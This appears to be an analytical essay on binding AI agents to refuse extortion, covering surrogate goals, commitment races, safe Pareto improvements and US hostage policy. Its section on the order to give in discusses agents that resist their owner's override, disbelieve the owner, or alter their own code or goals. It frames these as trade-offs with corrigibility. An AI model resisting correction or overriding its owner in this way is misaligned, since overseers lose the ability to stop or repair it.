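Simple machines are easier to verify than minds. Leskelä thinks such machines are too crude for most trade agreements but well suited to destructive threats. They might suit refusals equally well, because "pay nothing" is about as simple as an instruction can be. A lock on a bank account can work without any understanding of human values, and an inspector can check it without understanding the AI that runs the rest of the owner's business. Checking everything around the lock is harder. Leskelä points out that an agent may have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection. Similarly, an owner may have hidden a second key.

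Timing also matters. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that want the same resource. Each will eventually bargain through a program that can respond to the other's program. DiGiovanni calls T the first moment when each agent knows the single program that the other has committed to. After T, the programs determine what happens. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each does what it had planned for failed bargaining, which might be to walk away or fight.

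Before T, an agent can commit itself to limits on its program and try to prove them to the other agent, which may take time. It can open or close the channels that inform it of the other's commitments. It can also wait while it thinks or develops better ways to commit. DiGiovanni allows an agent to choose its program in stages. It might first hand its later decisions to a successor trained to follow a certain decision theory, or publish rules for its behavior that outsiders can audit, and settle the details afterwards.

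An owner therefore has to adopt the refusal, and the threatener has to verify it, before the threatener commits himself. Suppose the owner binds its agent on Monday and an inspection takes until Thursday. A threatener who commits himself on Wednesday to destroying the monastery unless someone pays him won't yet know about the refusal, and by Thursday neither side can back down. Schelling had made the same point about people, who need to show they are obstinate before the threat is made. This favours adopting a simple refusal early over perfecting a subtle one. How agents could handle commitments that turn out to be incompatible is a question for those who would rather deflect threats than refuse them.

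A threatener could also close his communication channel so that the owner's refusal can't influence him. DiGiovanni considers this risky, because the other side may do the same. It also gains the threatener nothing if he already expects most owners to have bound their agents. Leskelä thinks the potential victim has an advantage, because proving a commitment often takes some cooperation from the other side, and few people would help an extorter prove that he is serious. But some threateners can prove it without much help, for example by standing beside a library with a can of petrol.

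DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and leaves out the strategic choices of the humans who develop the AI agents. So no one in the model can intervene after T to tell an agent to pay.

### The order to give in

An AI that faithfully obeys its owner will resist a threat or give in to it, whichever the owner orders. Someone who holds the town hostage therefore doesn't need to persuade the agent. He can send his demand to the owner, who has the same reasons to give in as an owner without an agent and will order the agent to comply.

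Economists have found the same problem in contracts. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, explain that an employer's contract with a third-party agent has no strategic effect if the two can freely rewrite it. The contract is useful only if it makes the agent do something that would hurt the employer when the time comes. But at that point both could gain by cancelling the contract, and the opponent can foresee that they will.

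Gerratana and Koçkesen found an exception. A party to the contract who can't see what the opponent has done may suspect a trick when the other party asks to change the terms, and refuse. Owners who had cut themselves off from the news might similarly distrust an agent that asked for permission to pay a ransom. The exception doesn't hold in every game they studied, though, and it would rarely protect an owner from extortion, because a threatener wants the owner to know what he has taken and will send evidence, such as a video.

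To bind its owner, an agent has to refuse a later order from that owner. This conflicts with one of the main aims of AI safety research, corrigibility, which means that people can stop, retrain or redirect an AI system that turns out to have faults. Training is imperfect, and developers often discover faults only after a system is in use. An agent that resists its owner's change of mind about a ransom might also resist its owner's attempt to repair it.

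One compromise is an agent that obeys every order except those its owner gives under threat. The agent would have to judge when its owner is under threat, and an owner desperate to save a town would deny it. The owner might call the ransom a purchase, or a fee for information, as the Tate did when it recovered its Turners. To keep refusing, the agent would have to disbelieve its owner. People who want correctable AI are trying to avoid this kind of system, which decides for itself when its owner's orders no longer count.

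The amount of correctability an owner has to give up depends on the threat. Let o be the probability, as the threatener sees it, that an override will be available, meaning any way for the owner to change or cancel what the agent will do. If the owner would use an override to give in with probability 0.7, and the agent never gives in by itself, the credibility of the refusal is

1 − 0.7o.

Alice is deterred only if o is below 0.48 when she has her 500-dollar button, or below about 0.014 when she has a 10-dollar button. The last column of the table covers an owner who would certainly use any override it had.

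| Cost of carrying out the threat | Credibility needed | Highest o if the owner would give in 7 times in 10 | Highest o if the owner would always give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 dollars | 0.29 | No limit | 0.71 |
| 500 dollars | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 100 dollars | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 10 dollars | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

An owner can deter expensive threats and still keep its agent correctable much of the time. In the top row, an owner who gives in seven times in ten doesn't need to bind its agent. In the bottom row, which will often apply to human-centred owners, deterrence requires the threatener to be almost certain that no override exists.

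Getting o that low is also hard, because an owner usually has several ways around the agent's refusal. It might retrain the agent, cut off its power or ask the company that built it for help. It could also leave the agent alone and pay from an account the agent doesn't control, which would serve the threatener just as well. If there are ten such routes, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being available, the chance that at least one is available is almost 10 percent. That is low enough if the button costs 100 dollars, but nearly seven times too high if it costs 10. To keep o below 0.014, each route could have only about one chance in 700 of being available.

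Many owners may not want to rule out every way of giving in. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose the minimum offer they would accept and the cost they would pay for accepting less. Responders often chose a cost too low to bind them, even though proposers conceded more to those who did bind themselves.

### Dividing, delaying and narrowing the override

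An owner could keep an override but require several people to agree before anyone can use it. If three key-holders would each agree to give in with probability 0.7, and they decide independently, all three will agree about one time in three. That gives a credibility of 0.66, just short of what it takes to deter Alice. Reaching 0.99 would take 13 key-holders. But they would not decide independently if they all cared about the same town and saw the same pictures of it. Choosing people who care less would be better. Three strangers who would each agree one time in five give a credibility of 0.992.

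This arrangement resembles the bank manager in the legal view, and Schelling noticed a weakness in such arrangements. In his example, a house buyer could bet a third party 5,000 dollars that he won't pay more than 16,000 for the house. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling concludes that most contracts of this kind just move the negotiation to a third party, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede. Under a threat, the owner itself would try to persuade the key-holders. If it values the town at 400 and the threatener demands 30, it could offer them up to 370 for their consent.

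Schelling suggested that specialised institutions might develop whose success depended on a reputation for never renegotiating. A firm that held keys for hundreds of owners would lose its whole business if it ever let one of them back out, so it could turn down a very large bribe. Owners may also benefit from dividing the job among separate firms. *Credible Delegation* (Corts and Neher, 2003) found that delegation could survive renegotiation if a company used several agent firms with different owners, because each firm had to consider that the others' contracts might change. The paper models commercial competition, and nobody knows whether the result would hold for hostages. Key-holders can also become targets. Schelling mentions that employers can protect watchmen and policemen from threats by rotating them or assigning them in random pairs. An owner could similarly choose key-holders at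 random.

A second design lets the owner change the agent's instructions, but only after a delay, like the time lock on a vault. This works if the threatener has a lot to lose by waiting. If the police have a 5 percent chance of finding a kidnapper's hideout each day, he has about a 20 percent chance of lasting through a 30-day delay. But someone who has hidden a bomb or stolen an archive may be able to wait for months while losing almost nothing. A long delay would also be dangerous if the agent had a fault, since the fault would go on doing damage for 30 days.

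The most promising design limits the refusal to one kind of action and leaves the owner in control of everything else. Schelling's truck driver can't open the lock, but he can still stop the truck. Similarly, an owner could keep the power to shut down its agent at any moment, while a separate lock prevented anyone from sending money to a threatener. The owner could then shut down a faulty agent without making it possible to pay a ransom. The lock could also be simple enough for outsiders to inspect.

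This design works only for concessions that require somebody to act. If the threatener wants the owner to stop doing something, such as patrolling a strait or running a rival factory, switching off the agent gives him what he wants. The design is also hard to apply to an owner's whole wealth. A state could lock one fund, but it would still have taxes, land and prisoners to trade.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), in which Schelling reprinted his essay, describes agents with even narrower authority. Two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one wants to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's representatives may not even discuss other goods, the threat has to wait for another occasion. An owner could limit its trading agents in the same way, so that nobody could attach a threat to an ordinary deal. The threatener could still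 write to the owner directly, but he would have to threaten openly, without the cover of a legitimate negotiation.

### What can go wrong without a human

Hammond and colleagues observe that a commitment may be credible only so far as a human can't intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI. Their main example is Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, often called "Dead Hand", that was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. Once it was triggered, there would have been little chance to stop it. Leskelä adds that the Soviet government hardly mentioned the system to outsiders, which made little sense for a deterrent. She also notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken nuclear launches.

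A refusing agent can make the same kind of mistake. It does little harm if it takes a hoax for a real threat, but it may do a great deal of harm if it takes a real warning for a threat. For example, an agent that treated the reservoir firm's warning as extortion would lose the monastery.

When threats are rare, many of the agent's refusals will be such mistakes. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 conditional demands in a year and ten of them are threats. If it recognises all ten but misclassifies 2 percent of the rest, it will also refuse about 20 legitimate demands, so two refusals in three will be mistakes. Some of those demands might be court orders, tax bills or safety warnings. The owner could make the agent more lenient, but threateners would then disguise their demands as fines or invoices. Letting the owner correct the classification would restore the override, because an owner who wanted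 to give in could reclassify the threat. An independent court could correct the classification for a private owner, but a state might have to trust a foreign court.

Keeping a human in charge doesn't always prevent mistakes either. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to defer to automated systems. Operators might therefore fail to override a mistake that looks like a sensible decision, while a threatener could still count on the owner to use the override when hostages were visibly about to die.

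Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and limiting where AI systems may make binding commitments, and they mention existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command. They also want researchers to develop agents that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. That would reduce the damage from mistakes, but a threatener will try to make the threat count as a change in circumstances that justifies renegotiating.

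Whether an owner should accept these risks depends on how often it expects threats and how much it would lose from a mistake. Suppose that binding its agent would spare an owner one demand for 30 every year but create some yearly chance of a mistaken or unsuccessful refusal that destroyed the town. If the town is worth 400, binding the agent is worthwhile only if that chance is below 7.5 percent a year. Even at 5 percent, the owner would be more likely than not to lose the town within 14 years. An owner who considers the town irreplaceable might reasonably prefer to keep paying.

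## The view that threats should be deflected or refused only in part

An agent that can't give in endangers its owner whenever it meets a threatener who can't back down. Some researchers therefore think owners shouldn't aim for blanket refusal, even if they could make it credible. They would rather reduce the harm done when threats fail, or refuse just often enough that making threats isn't worthwhile.

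### Races to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents that judge every choice purely by its future consequences both bullies and cowards. They are bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation to lose. Among such agents, the first to commit can largely control the others. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away his steering wheel, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

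Resolving to stand up to bullies can cause the same kind of crash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide, early on, to punish bullying heavily. They have slightly different ideas of a fair division, so when they meet years later, each mistakes the other's reasonable request for bullying, and they go to war. Two states could end up in the same position if each regarded its own sanctions as lawful and the other's as blackmail, and neither could revise its commitment.

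DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives the example of two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of it. Because verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. If an AI could get half the resource peacefully and would get nothing from a conflict, demanding 60 percent is worth the risk when it thinks the chance that the other will yield is greater than five in six. If both AIs think this, both will make the demand and get nothing.

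One remedy is an escape clause, under which each AI drops its demand if the other turns out to have made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni points out that each AI might leave the clause out because it expects the other to exploit it by demanding more.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent machines may not foresee a catastrophic conflict, because the pressure to commit early is pressure to commit before thinking. An AI may therefore bind itself while it is less wise than it will later become. AIs could also bind themselves more firmly than people can, by altering their own code. He calls these strong claims that he holds weakly. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

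### Giving the threatener something else to aim at

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives its agent so that threateners will target something the owner doesn't mind losing. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the next year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a woman who makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her.

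*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), which describes building such goals into language models, gives a more ordinary example. Alice announces that she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, Bob leaves the market, as he would have if it had given in to the original threat. If it refuses, Alice burns the money and Bob's business is unharmed.

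To see what each side gains, say that Bob's departure would be worth 300 dollars to Alice and cost him 500, that the advertisements would cost him 2,000, and that his agent gives in six times in ten. Threatening the advertisements is then worth

0.6 × 300 − 0.4 × 100 = 140 dollars

to Alice, and costs Bob 1,100 dollars on average. Threatening to burn the money is also worth 140 dollars to her, but Bob's expected loss falls to 300 dollars, because refusing no longer hurts him. Small changes to the arrangement can undo this.

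| Change to the arrangement | What the burning threat is worth to Alice | What she threatens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 dollars | Either |
| The agent gives in to burning threats only five times in ten | 100 dollars | Advertisements |
| Alice has to burn 200 dollars | 100 dollars | Advertisements |
| Alice has to burn only 50 dollars | 160 dollars | Burning money |
| Alice sees one chance in five that the agent doesn't care about burnt money and will refuse | 92 dollars | Advertisements |

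The agent has to give in to the new threat as often as to the old one, or Alice will go back to threatening advertisements. This is hard to achieve because an agent that knows no real harm is coming may be inclined to refuse. Bob can more easily break the tie in the first row, by making the agent care very slightly more about burnt money or give in slightly less often to threats of advertisements.

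Carrying out the surrogate threat also has to cost the threatener about as much as carrying out the original one. If burning 50 dollars were enough, Alice would accept the surrogate, but people who had never thought Bob worth threatening would start threatening him too. Someone who would gain only 60 dollars from his departure loses 4 dollars on average by threatening the advertisements, but gains 16 by threatening to burn 50 dollars. For this reason, Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. Neutrality also gives surrogate goals an advantage over refusal, because a threatener who loses nothing when an owner adopts one has no reason to punish the owner for it or to rush to commit herself first.

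Alice must also believe that the agent has the goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann notes that people usually infer what someone cares about from what he does. An agent that spent all its time preventing people from burning money would convince Alice but be useless to Bob, and an agent that works on Bob's business gives no sign of caring about burnt money. An agent with the goal also has a reason to hide it, since nobody will threaten to burn money if the agent doesn't seem to mind. Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems will have goals that others can inspect, and suggests building in the surrogate goal from the start.

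Another reason to doubt deflection is that Bob will want to overrule his agent when it is about to give up his market to stop a stranger burning her own money. An owner's power to override its agent already weakens a refusal, because the owner might use it to give in. With a surrogate goal, the owner might use it to stop the agent from giving in, and a threatener who expects this will instead threaten what the owner actually cares about. An owner who relies on deflection therefore still has to bind itself.

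Bob could make up for Alice's doubts by making the surrogate threat cheaper for her. If she is 95 percent sure that the agent has the surrogate goal, she will prefer the burning threat as long as it costs her less than about 72 dollars. If she is only 80 percent sure, it has to cost less than 8 dollars, and a threat that cheap would invite many small threats. Costs that only the threatener knows create the same trade-off. For example, if Alice has a secret discount that lets her buy the advertisements for 80 dollars, she will threaten to buy them instead. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) sets out to model this trade-off.

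Two further problems arise even if Alice believes in the surrogate goal. First, she may threaten both the surrogate and what the agent originally cared about to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests a surrogate that can grow, such as a sphere that the agent minds more the larger it is, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by making a bigger sphere. Second, the agent may want to protect its new goal by adopting a surrogate for the surrogate, or it may want to delete the new goal. Yudkowsky considered this a reason to reject the idea. Baumann thinks the agent could also care about keeping its goals as they are, though he admits that this may not be a satisfactory solution.

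### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each country's parliament lets a commission decide whether to send the army to demand the desert or hold the army back. The first number in each cell is what Aliceland gets.

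| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can agree that neither country will raise an army and that a commission wanting to demand the desert must send only its country's leader. They also tell the commissions to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were worth −3 to each side, although it is really worth 1. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Whenever those choices would have led to war, the two leaders now meet in the desert instead, and nobody dies.

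Formally, let Γ be the original game and Γ′ the new one, let Π(Γ) be whatever outcome the representatives reach when they play Γ, and let uᵢ be the true value of an outcome to party i. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if

uᵢ(Π(Γ′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every party i, with certainty.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have to assume that the representatives never choose a strategy when another would serve them better whatever the opponent did, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each parliament also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, or one could send an army against an undefended neighbour.

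The parties don't have to agree about who would have won. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who does. In one of their examples, the players agree what they will really do, and what they will pay each other, after each possible result of a symbolic version of the game. They then play the symbolic version. Every outcome is now worth half its old value plus 2.5. The winner still gets 5, but a crash leaves each driver with −2 instead of −9, so even a driver who is sure of winning loses nothing by agreeing.

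Even if an agreement would leave every side better off, some sides may not want to make it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) look for conditions under which every side would. Their players act through programs that can read each other's code. A "renegotiation program" first bargains as its owner would have bargained anyway. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. For example, instead of fighting a war over a territory, two countries might accept a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have.

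DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player will be at least as willing to use such a program as any other, provided that

- the players choose their programs independently,
- each program can read the other exactly, and
- each player is certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

The two sides might still insist on different improvements. In a fuller version of the scheme, each program therefore offers a set of acceptable outcomes, and the players take one that is in both sets. Under similar assumptions about beliefs, each player is sure to do no worse than in the efficient outcome it likes least. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* illustrates this with a territory worth 100 and a war in which each side loses 50. Neither country can end up worse off than if it had handed over the whole territory. If a human-centred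 owner and a threatener both used such programs, the owner would similarly do no worse than if it had met the demand in full, which protects the town but not the owner's money.

DiGiovanni's agenda lists ways the scheme could still go wrong. Agents who expect failed bargaining to be harmless may demand more, much as people with insurance may take less care. An agent can guard against this by joining the scheme only if the other side's demands don't depend on whether it joins. But the other side may already have raised its demand, say from 50 to 60 percent, because it expected most agents to join. Agents who stay out may also bargain harder against those who join.

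Developers could accidentally rule out these improvements, for instance by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni also thinks surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. This is a problem for owners who want to bind their agents to refuse threats as early as possible. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and then committing to refuse, so that anyone who wants to punish the refusal will target the surrogate goal.

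### Refusing only some of the time

An owner could also give in at random, but rarely enough that making threats isn't worthwhile. In the earlier example, Alice threatens to press a button that destroys Bob's 10,000 dollars. Pressing it costs her 500 dollars, and she gains 1,000 if Bob gives in. She won't threaten him if she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to refuse, so Bob can give in almost one time in three. If he gives in 33 times in 100, she loses 5 dollars on average by threatening him, but at 34 times in 100 she gains 10.

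The online post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends this kind of policy. The same reasoning applies when two people must agree on how to divide ten dollars or get nothing, and one of them demands nine whatever happens. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/9, so that the demander averages a little less than the five dollars he could have had from an even split.

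Mixed refusal deters the same threats as blanket refusal if the owner estimates the numbers correctly, and the owner loses less when somebody makes a threat anyway. How much less depends on what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat.

| Cost to Alice of pressing the button | Limit on how often Bob can give in | Bob's average loss near that limit if she threatens him anyway |
|---|---|---|
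| 5,000 dollars | 83% | 2,500 dollars |
| 500 dollars | 33% | 7,000 dollars |
| 100 dollars | 9% | 9,182 dollars |
| 10 dollars | 1% | 9,911 dollars |

If the owner refused every threat, he would lose 10,000 dollars each time. Mixed refusal saves a lot of money when the threat is expensive to carry out but almost none when it is cheap, so it is least useful to owners of things that a match can destroy.

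Bob also has to know Alice's gains and costs. If pressing the button really costs her 250 dollars, a policy of giving in 33 times in 100 earns her about 160 dollars per threat on average, so she can keep threatening him. If it really costs her 2,000, he could have given in two times in three, so he refuses far more often than he needs to. An owner who knows only that the cost lies between 100 and 1,000 dollars has to assume it is 100 and give in less than one time in eleven.

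Alice has a reason to mislead Bob, too. If she convinces him that pressing the button would cost her 5,000 dollars, he will give in 83 times in 100, and each threat will earn her 745 dollars on average. The lie would also make her threat harder to believe, but Bob still can't safely take her word for what she stands to lose.

A comment under the post raises a more basic doubt. The owner wants a policy that doesn't depend on the threatener's, so that she will adapt to it, but she has the same reason to make threats whatever the owner's policy is. Randomising doesn't settle which of them gives way, although it makes a stalemate less harmful to the owner.

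### What defenders of refusal can answer

Deflection still leaves the owner with losses. Bob's expected loss fell from 1,100 dollars to 300, but all of that 300 comes from giving in, and Baumann accepts that extorters could still take Bob's resources and grow more powerful. If Bob could refuse so credibly that nobody threatened him, he would lose nothing. Oesterheld has himself pointed to a related gap in the case for safe Pareto improvements. They are better than how the parties would otherwise have bargained, but some third policy might be better still. Refusing may be that policy for an owner who can make others believe the refusal.

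A surrogate may also attract people whose conscience or fear of prison would have stopped them from making the original threat. Many more people would melt some platinum for money than the few who would kill a hostage for it. Baumann mentions that threatening to make the sphere could be more attractive because death threats are illegal. A neutral surrogate would have to offset the loss of both the legal deterrent and the threatener's scruples, which vary from person to person.

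Threateners who benefit from the real harm are harder to deflect. If damaging Bob's business would bring Alice 40 dollars' worth of his customers, the advertisements cost her a net 60 dollars, and she will prefer them to burning 100 dollars. Jihadist captors who wanted revenge on the United States as well as money would have had little reason to accept a harmless substitute.

Mixed refusal still sacrifices hostages. If 30 threats arrive despite a policy of giving in to one in three at random, the owner will refuse about 20. Whenever the draw requires refusal, the owner will want to draw again, so mixed refusal has the same time inconsistency as full refusal. Threateners would also struggle to check the policy from the owner's record. An owner who actually gives in half the time has about a one-in-three chance of refusing at least four of six threats, and so of appearing to follow the policy.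 The owner would need a lottery that outsiders could inspect and an agent bound to obey it, but an owner with both could bind the agent to refuse every time.

### Whether a city or a life can have a surrogate

People already care intensely about some symbols. Baumann tentatively suggests that anger over burnt flags and holy books might work as a surrogate for the fate of a country or a religion. But nobody chose those feelings to deflect threats, and a government couldn't easily create new ones. Voters who would pay a ransom for a town wouldn't let the treasury pay the same sum to stop someone from making a platinum sphere. An AI agent might truly care about preventing the sphere, but it could pay only if its owner let it.

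It is also difficult to make the surrogate as hard to attack as the original. Someone who has got past the guards can burn a library with a match, but few people can get that far. A neutral surrogate would have to be just as hard to reach, perhaps a worthless object in a separate building with the same locks and guards. The owner would then have to pay to guard two buildings, one of which it doesn't care about. Hostages are harder still to match, because a kidnapper who already holds them has done the difficult part and would have to start again to get hold of anything else.

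Other people usually care about the same lives and places. Baumann gives the example of a woman whose relatives also want her to live. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, a threat against her life puts pressure on the whole family rather than on just one person, so an extorter may go back to threatening her life. Far more people love an old city, including many with no AI agent and no surrogate goal. They would all have to care about the same substitute before a threat to it could put as much pressure on them as a threat to the city.

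## Whether public pressure and new leaders undo a refusal

People who love a city can vote, go on strike or dismiss the person in charge of protecting it. An owner's refusal therefore has to withstand pressure from the people the owner answers to, and the owner's successor has to uphold it. An influential theory in political science suggests that public scrutiny should make a refusal firmer, although pessimists expect both public pressure and new leaders to undo it.

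### Audience costs

James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader keeps choosing whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. An opponent should therefore take a leader more seriously if he would lose his job by backing down.

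In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether the public punishes leaders who make threats and then back down, and found that it does under a wide range of conditions. Party loyalty doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment run between Donald Trump's election in 2016 and his inauguration, Republicans and Democrats punished him equally for making a threat and backing down.

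A refusal commitment is also a public stand, so giving in to a threat should carry an audience cost too. But a leader who refuses may be blamed for the deaths that follow. Write a for the support he loses by breaking his word and b for the support he loses by letting the hostages die, on the same scale as his other losses. In the earlier example, the owner lost 80 by conceding and so refused whenever the harm H was below 80. Now he refuses whenever

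H < 80 + a − b.

If a is 40 and b is 10, the limit rises to 110, and he will let the old quarter, worth 100, be destroyed. If a is 10 and b is 40, the limit falls to 50, and he will pay to save even the monastery, worth 60. Fearon's theory is about a, while b is what hostages' families try to raise.

Real crises suggest that a is often small. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, studied crises since 1945 and found none in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. People cared much more about the policy itself than about whether the leader had kept his word. Leaders also tend to keep their threats vague enough to back out of. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a researcher's summary of his own experiments, adds that audiences care more about a leader's competence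 than about the country's reputation. A leader who breaks his word and brings every hostage home may therefore look very competent.

Most of Snyder and Borghard's cases involve threats to use force, but one is a hostage crisis. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. President Jimmy Carter said the nation would "never yield to blackmail", and reportedly told a White House briefing that American honour was more important than the hostages' lives. When pollsters put that choice to the public in December 1980, 52 percent said the lives were more important. The public put honour first only when the question implied that no policy was likely to save the hostages.

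During the Iran hostage crisis, the public pressed Carter to act rather than concede. His approval rating rose from 32 to 61 percent in the first month, when most people opposed both bombing and a rescue attempt. As the months passed, they lost patience. By April 1980, 51 percent would have approved of a military strike if Iran put the hostages on trial, even if the strike endangered them. After the rescue mission failed that month, 70 percent said the government had been right to try and should try again. Public pressure is most likely to become pressure to concede when soldiers can't reach the hostages, or when the threatener can destroy what he holds before anyone arrives.

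### The American policy from Nixon to Reagan

The United States had bought captives back since the 1790s, when, according to the defence website War on the Rocks, Congress sent a million dollars to Algiers to free ships and their crews. On 1 March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats and a Belgian at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, who had murdered Senator Robert Kennedy. The modern refusal began the next day, when a reporter asked about this and President Richard Nixon (1973), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that "we will not pay blackmail".

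Chatham House's *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (2022) describes Nixon's answer as seemingly off the cuff, and the doctrine that grew from it as a product of chance. It also says he ruled out negotiation, but according to the transcript he ruled out giving in and said that a senior official was on his way to Khartoum for discussions. The gunmen killed all three diplomats. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) says the policy was "sealed in blood". The deaths probably made the policy harder to abandon, since any later president who abandoned it would have had to explain what the diplomats had died for.

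Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 after promising to be ruthless with terrorists. In June 1985 he said that America would never make concessions to them because doing so would only invite more terrorism (Reagan Library, 1985). Later that year he agreed to send missiles to Iran, through Israel, in the hope of freeing Americans held in Lebanon.

At a White House meeting on 7 December 1985, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued that further arms sales to Iran would be illegal. According to his diary, which the Iran-Contra Independent Counsel quotes in *Part VIII Officers of the Department of Defense*, Reagan answered that he could deal with charges of illegality, but not with the charge that "big strong President Reagan passed up a chance to free hostages". Reagan held back that day, but in January he approved a plan to exchange 4,000 anti-tank missiles for five hostages,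 and then authorised the CIA to sell weapons to Iran directly.

Reagan's reported answer is the clearest evidence that audience costs can push a leader towards conceding. His reputation for toughness should have held him to his word, but it became a reason to break it, because a strong president was supposed to get people home. The public might also have punished him for giving in, so he did it secretly. Secrecy protected him from blame for conceding, but not from blame for abandoning the hostages, since everyone could see that they were still missing. A leader who can concede in secret therefore has a smaller a and the same b.

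When the press exposed the arms sales to Iran, Reagan denied that he had traded weapons for hostages, in *Address to the Nation on the Iran Arms and Contra Aid Controversy* (1986). In March 1987 he admitted that the evidence showed otherwise. He said he had let his "personal concern for the hostages" spill over into his strategy towards Iran, which suggests that public opinion wasn't the only pressure on him. In 1990 the next president's spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said many people thought contact with the hostages' families had guided Reagan's actions. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's *Terry Anderson Begins Sixth Year of Captivity* (1990), in the Senate record, reprints the newspaper report that quotes Fitzwater. Fitzwater had an interest in making his own president look steadier, but Reagan's explanation was much the same.

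President George H. W. Bush met the sister of Terry Anderson, a journalist who had by then been held captive for five years. Bush said he had to keep a "delicate balance" between caring about the hostages and not letting their captors think that holding them was worthwhile. The change of president had made the policy firmer, at least in public, partly because Bush had watched his predecessor get into trouble.

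### The families' campaign and the deals since

By 2002 the details of American hostage policy were in a classified directive. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), a former head of the FBI's crisis negotiation unit reportedly said officials had interpreted the no-concessions rule flexibly. Someone making a threat could therefore read the public slogan but not the detailed policy, and had some reason to suspect that the two differed.

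In 2014 ISIS murdered James Foley and other American hostages, and their families publicly criticised how the government had treated them. Foley's mother, Diane, set up a foundation in his name. *Bringing Americans Home* (Loertscher 2019), which the foundation published, was the first review from outside the government of how hostage families had fared. The families' campaign won several changes. In 2015 President Obama created an office to coordinate the recovery of hostages, appointed a special envoy, gave families a contact in government, and ended the threat of prosecution. But his new directive kept the no-concessions policy, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

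Obama had already shown the limits of the no-concessions policy a few months before Foley's death, when he released five senior Taliban prisoners from Guantanamo Bay in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held for five years. Later presidents have made most of their deals with governments. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says the official policy is still to concede nothing to terrorist groups, but practice has varied for Americans whom the government calls "wrongfully detained".

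- In September 2023, under President Joe Biden, Iran freed five Americans. The United States released five Iranians and allowed about $6 billion of frozen Iranian money to move to Qatar.
- In August 2024, also under Biden, Russia freed the reporter Evan Gershkovich and others in an exchange that sent home a Russian assassin from a German prison.
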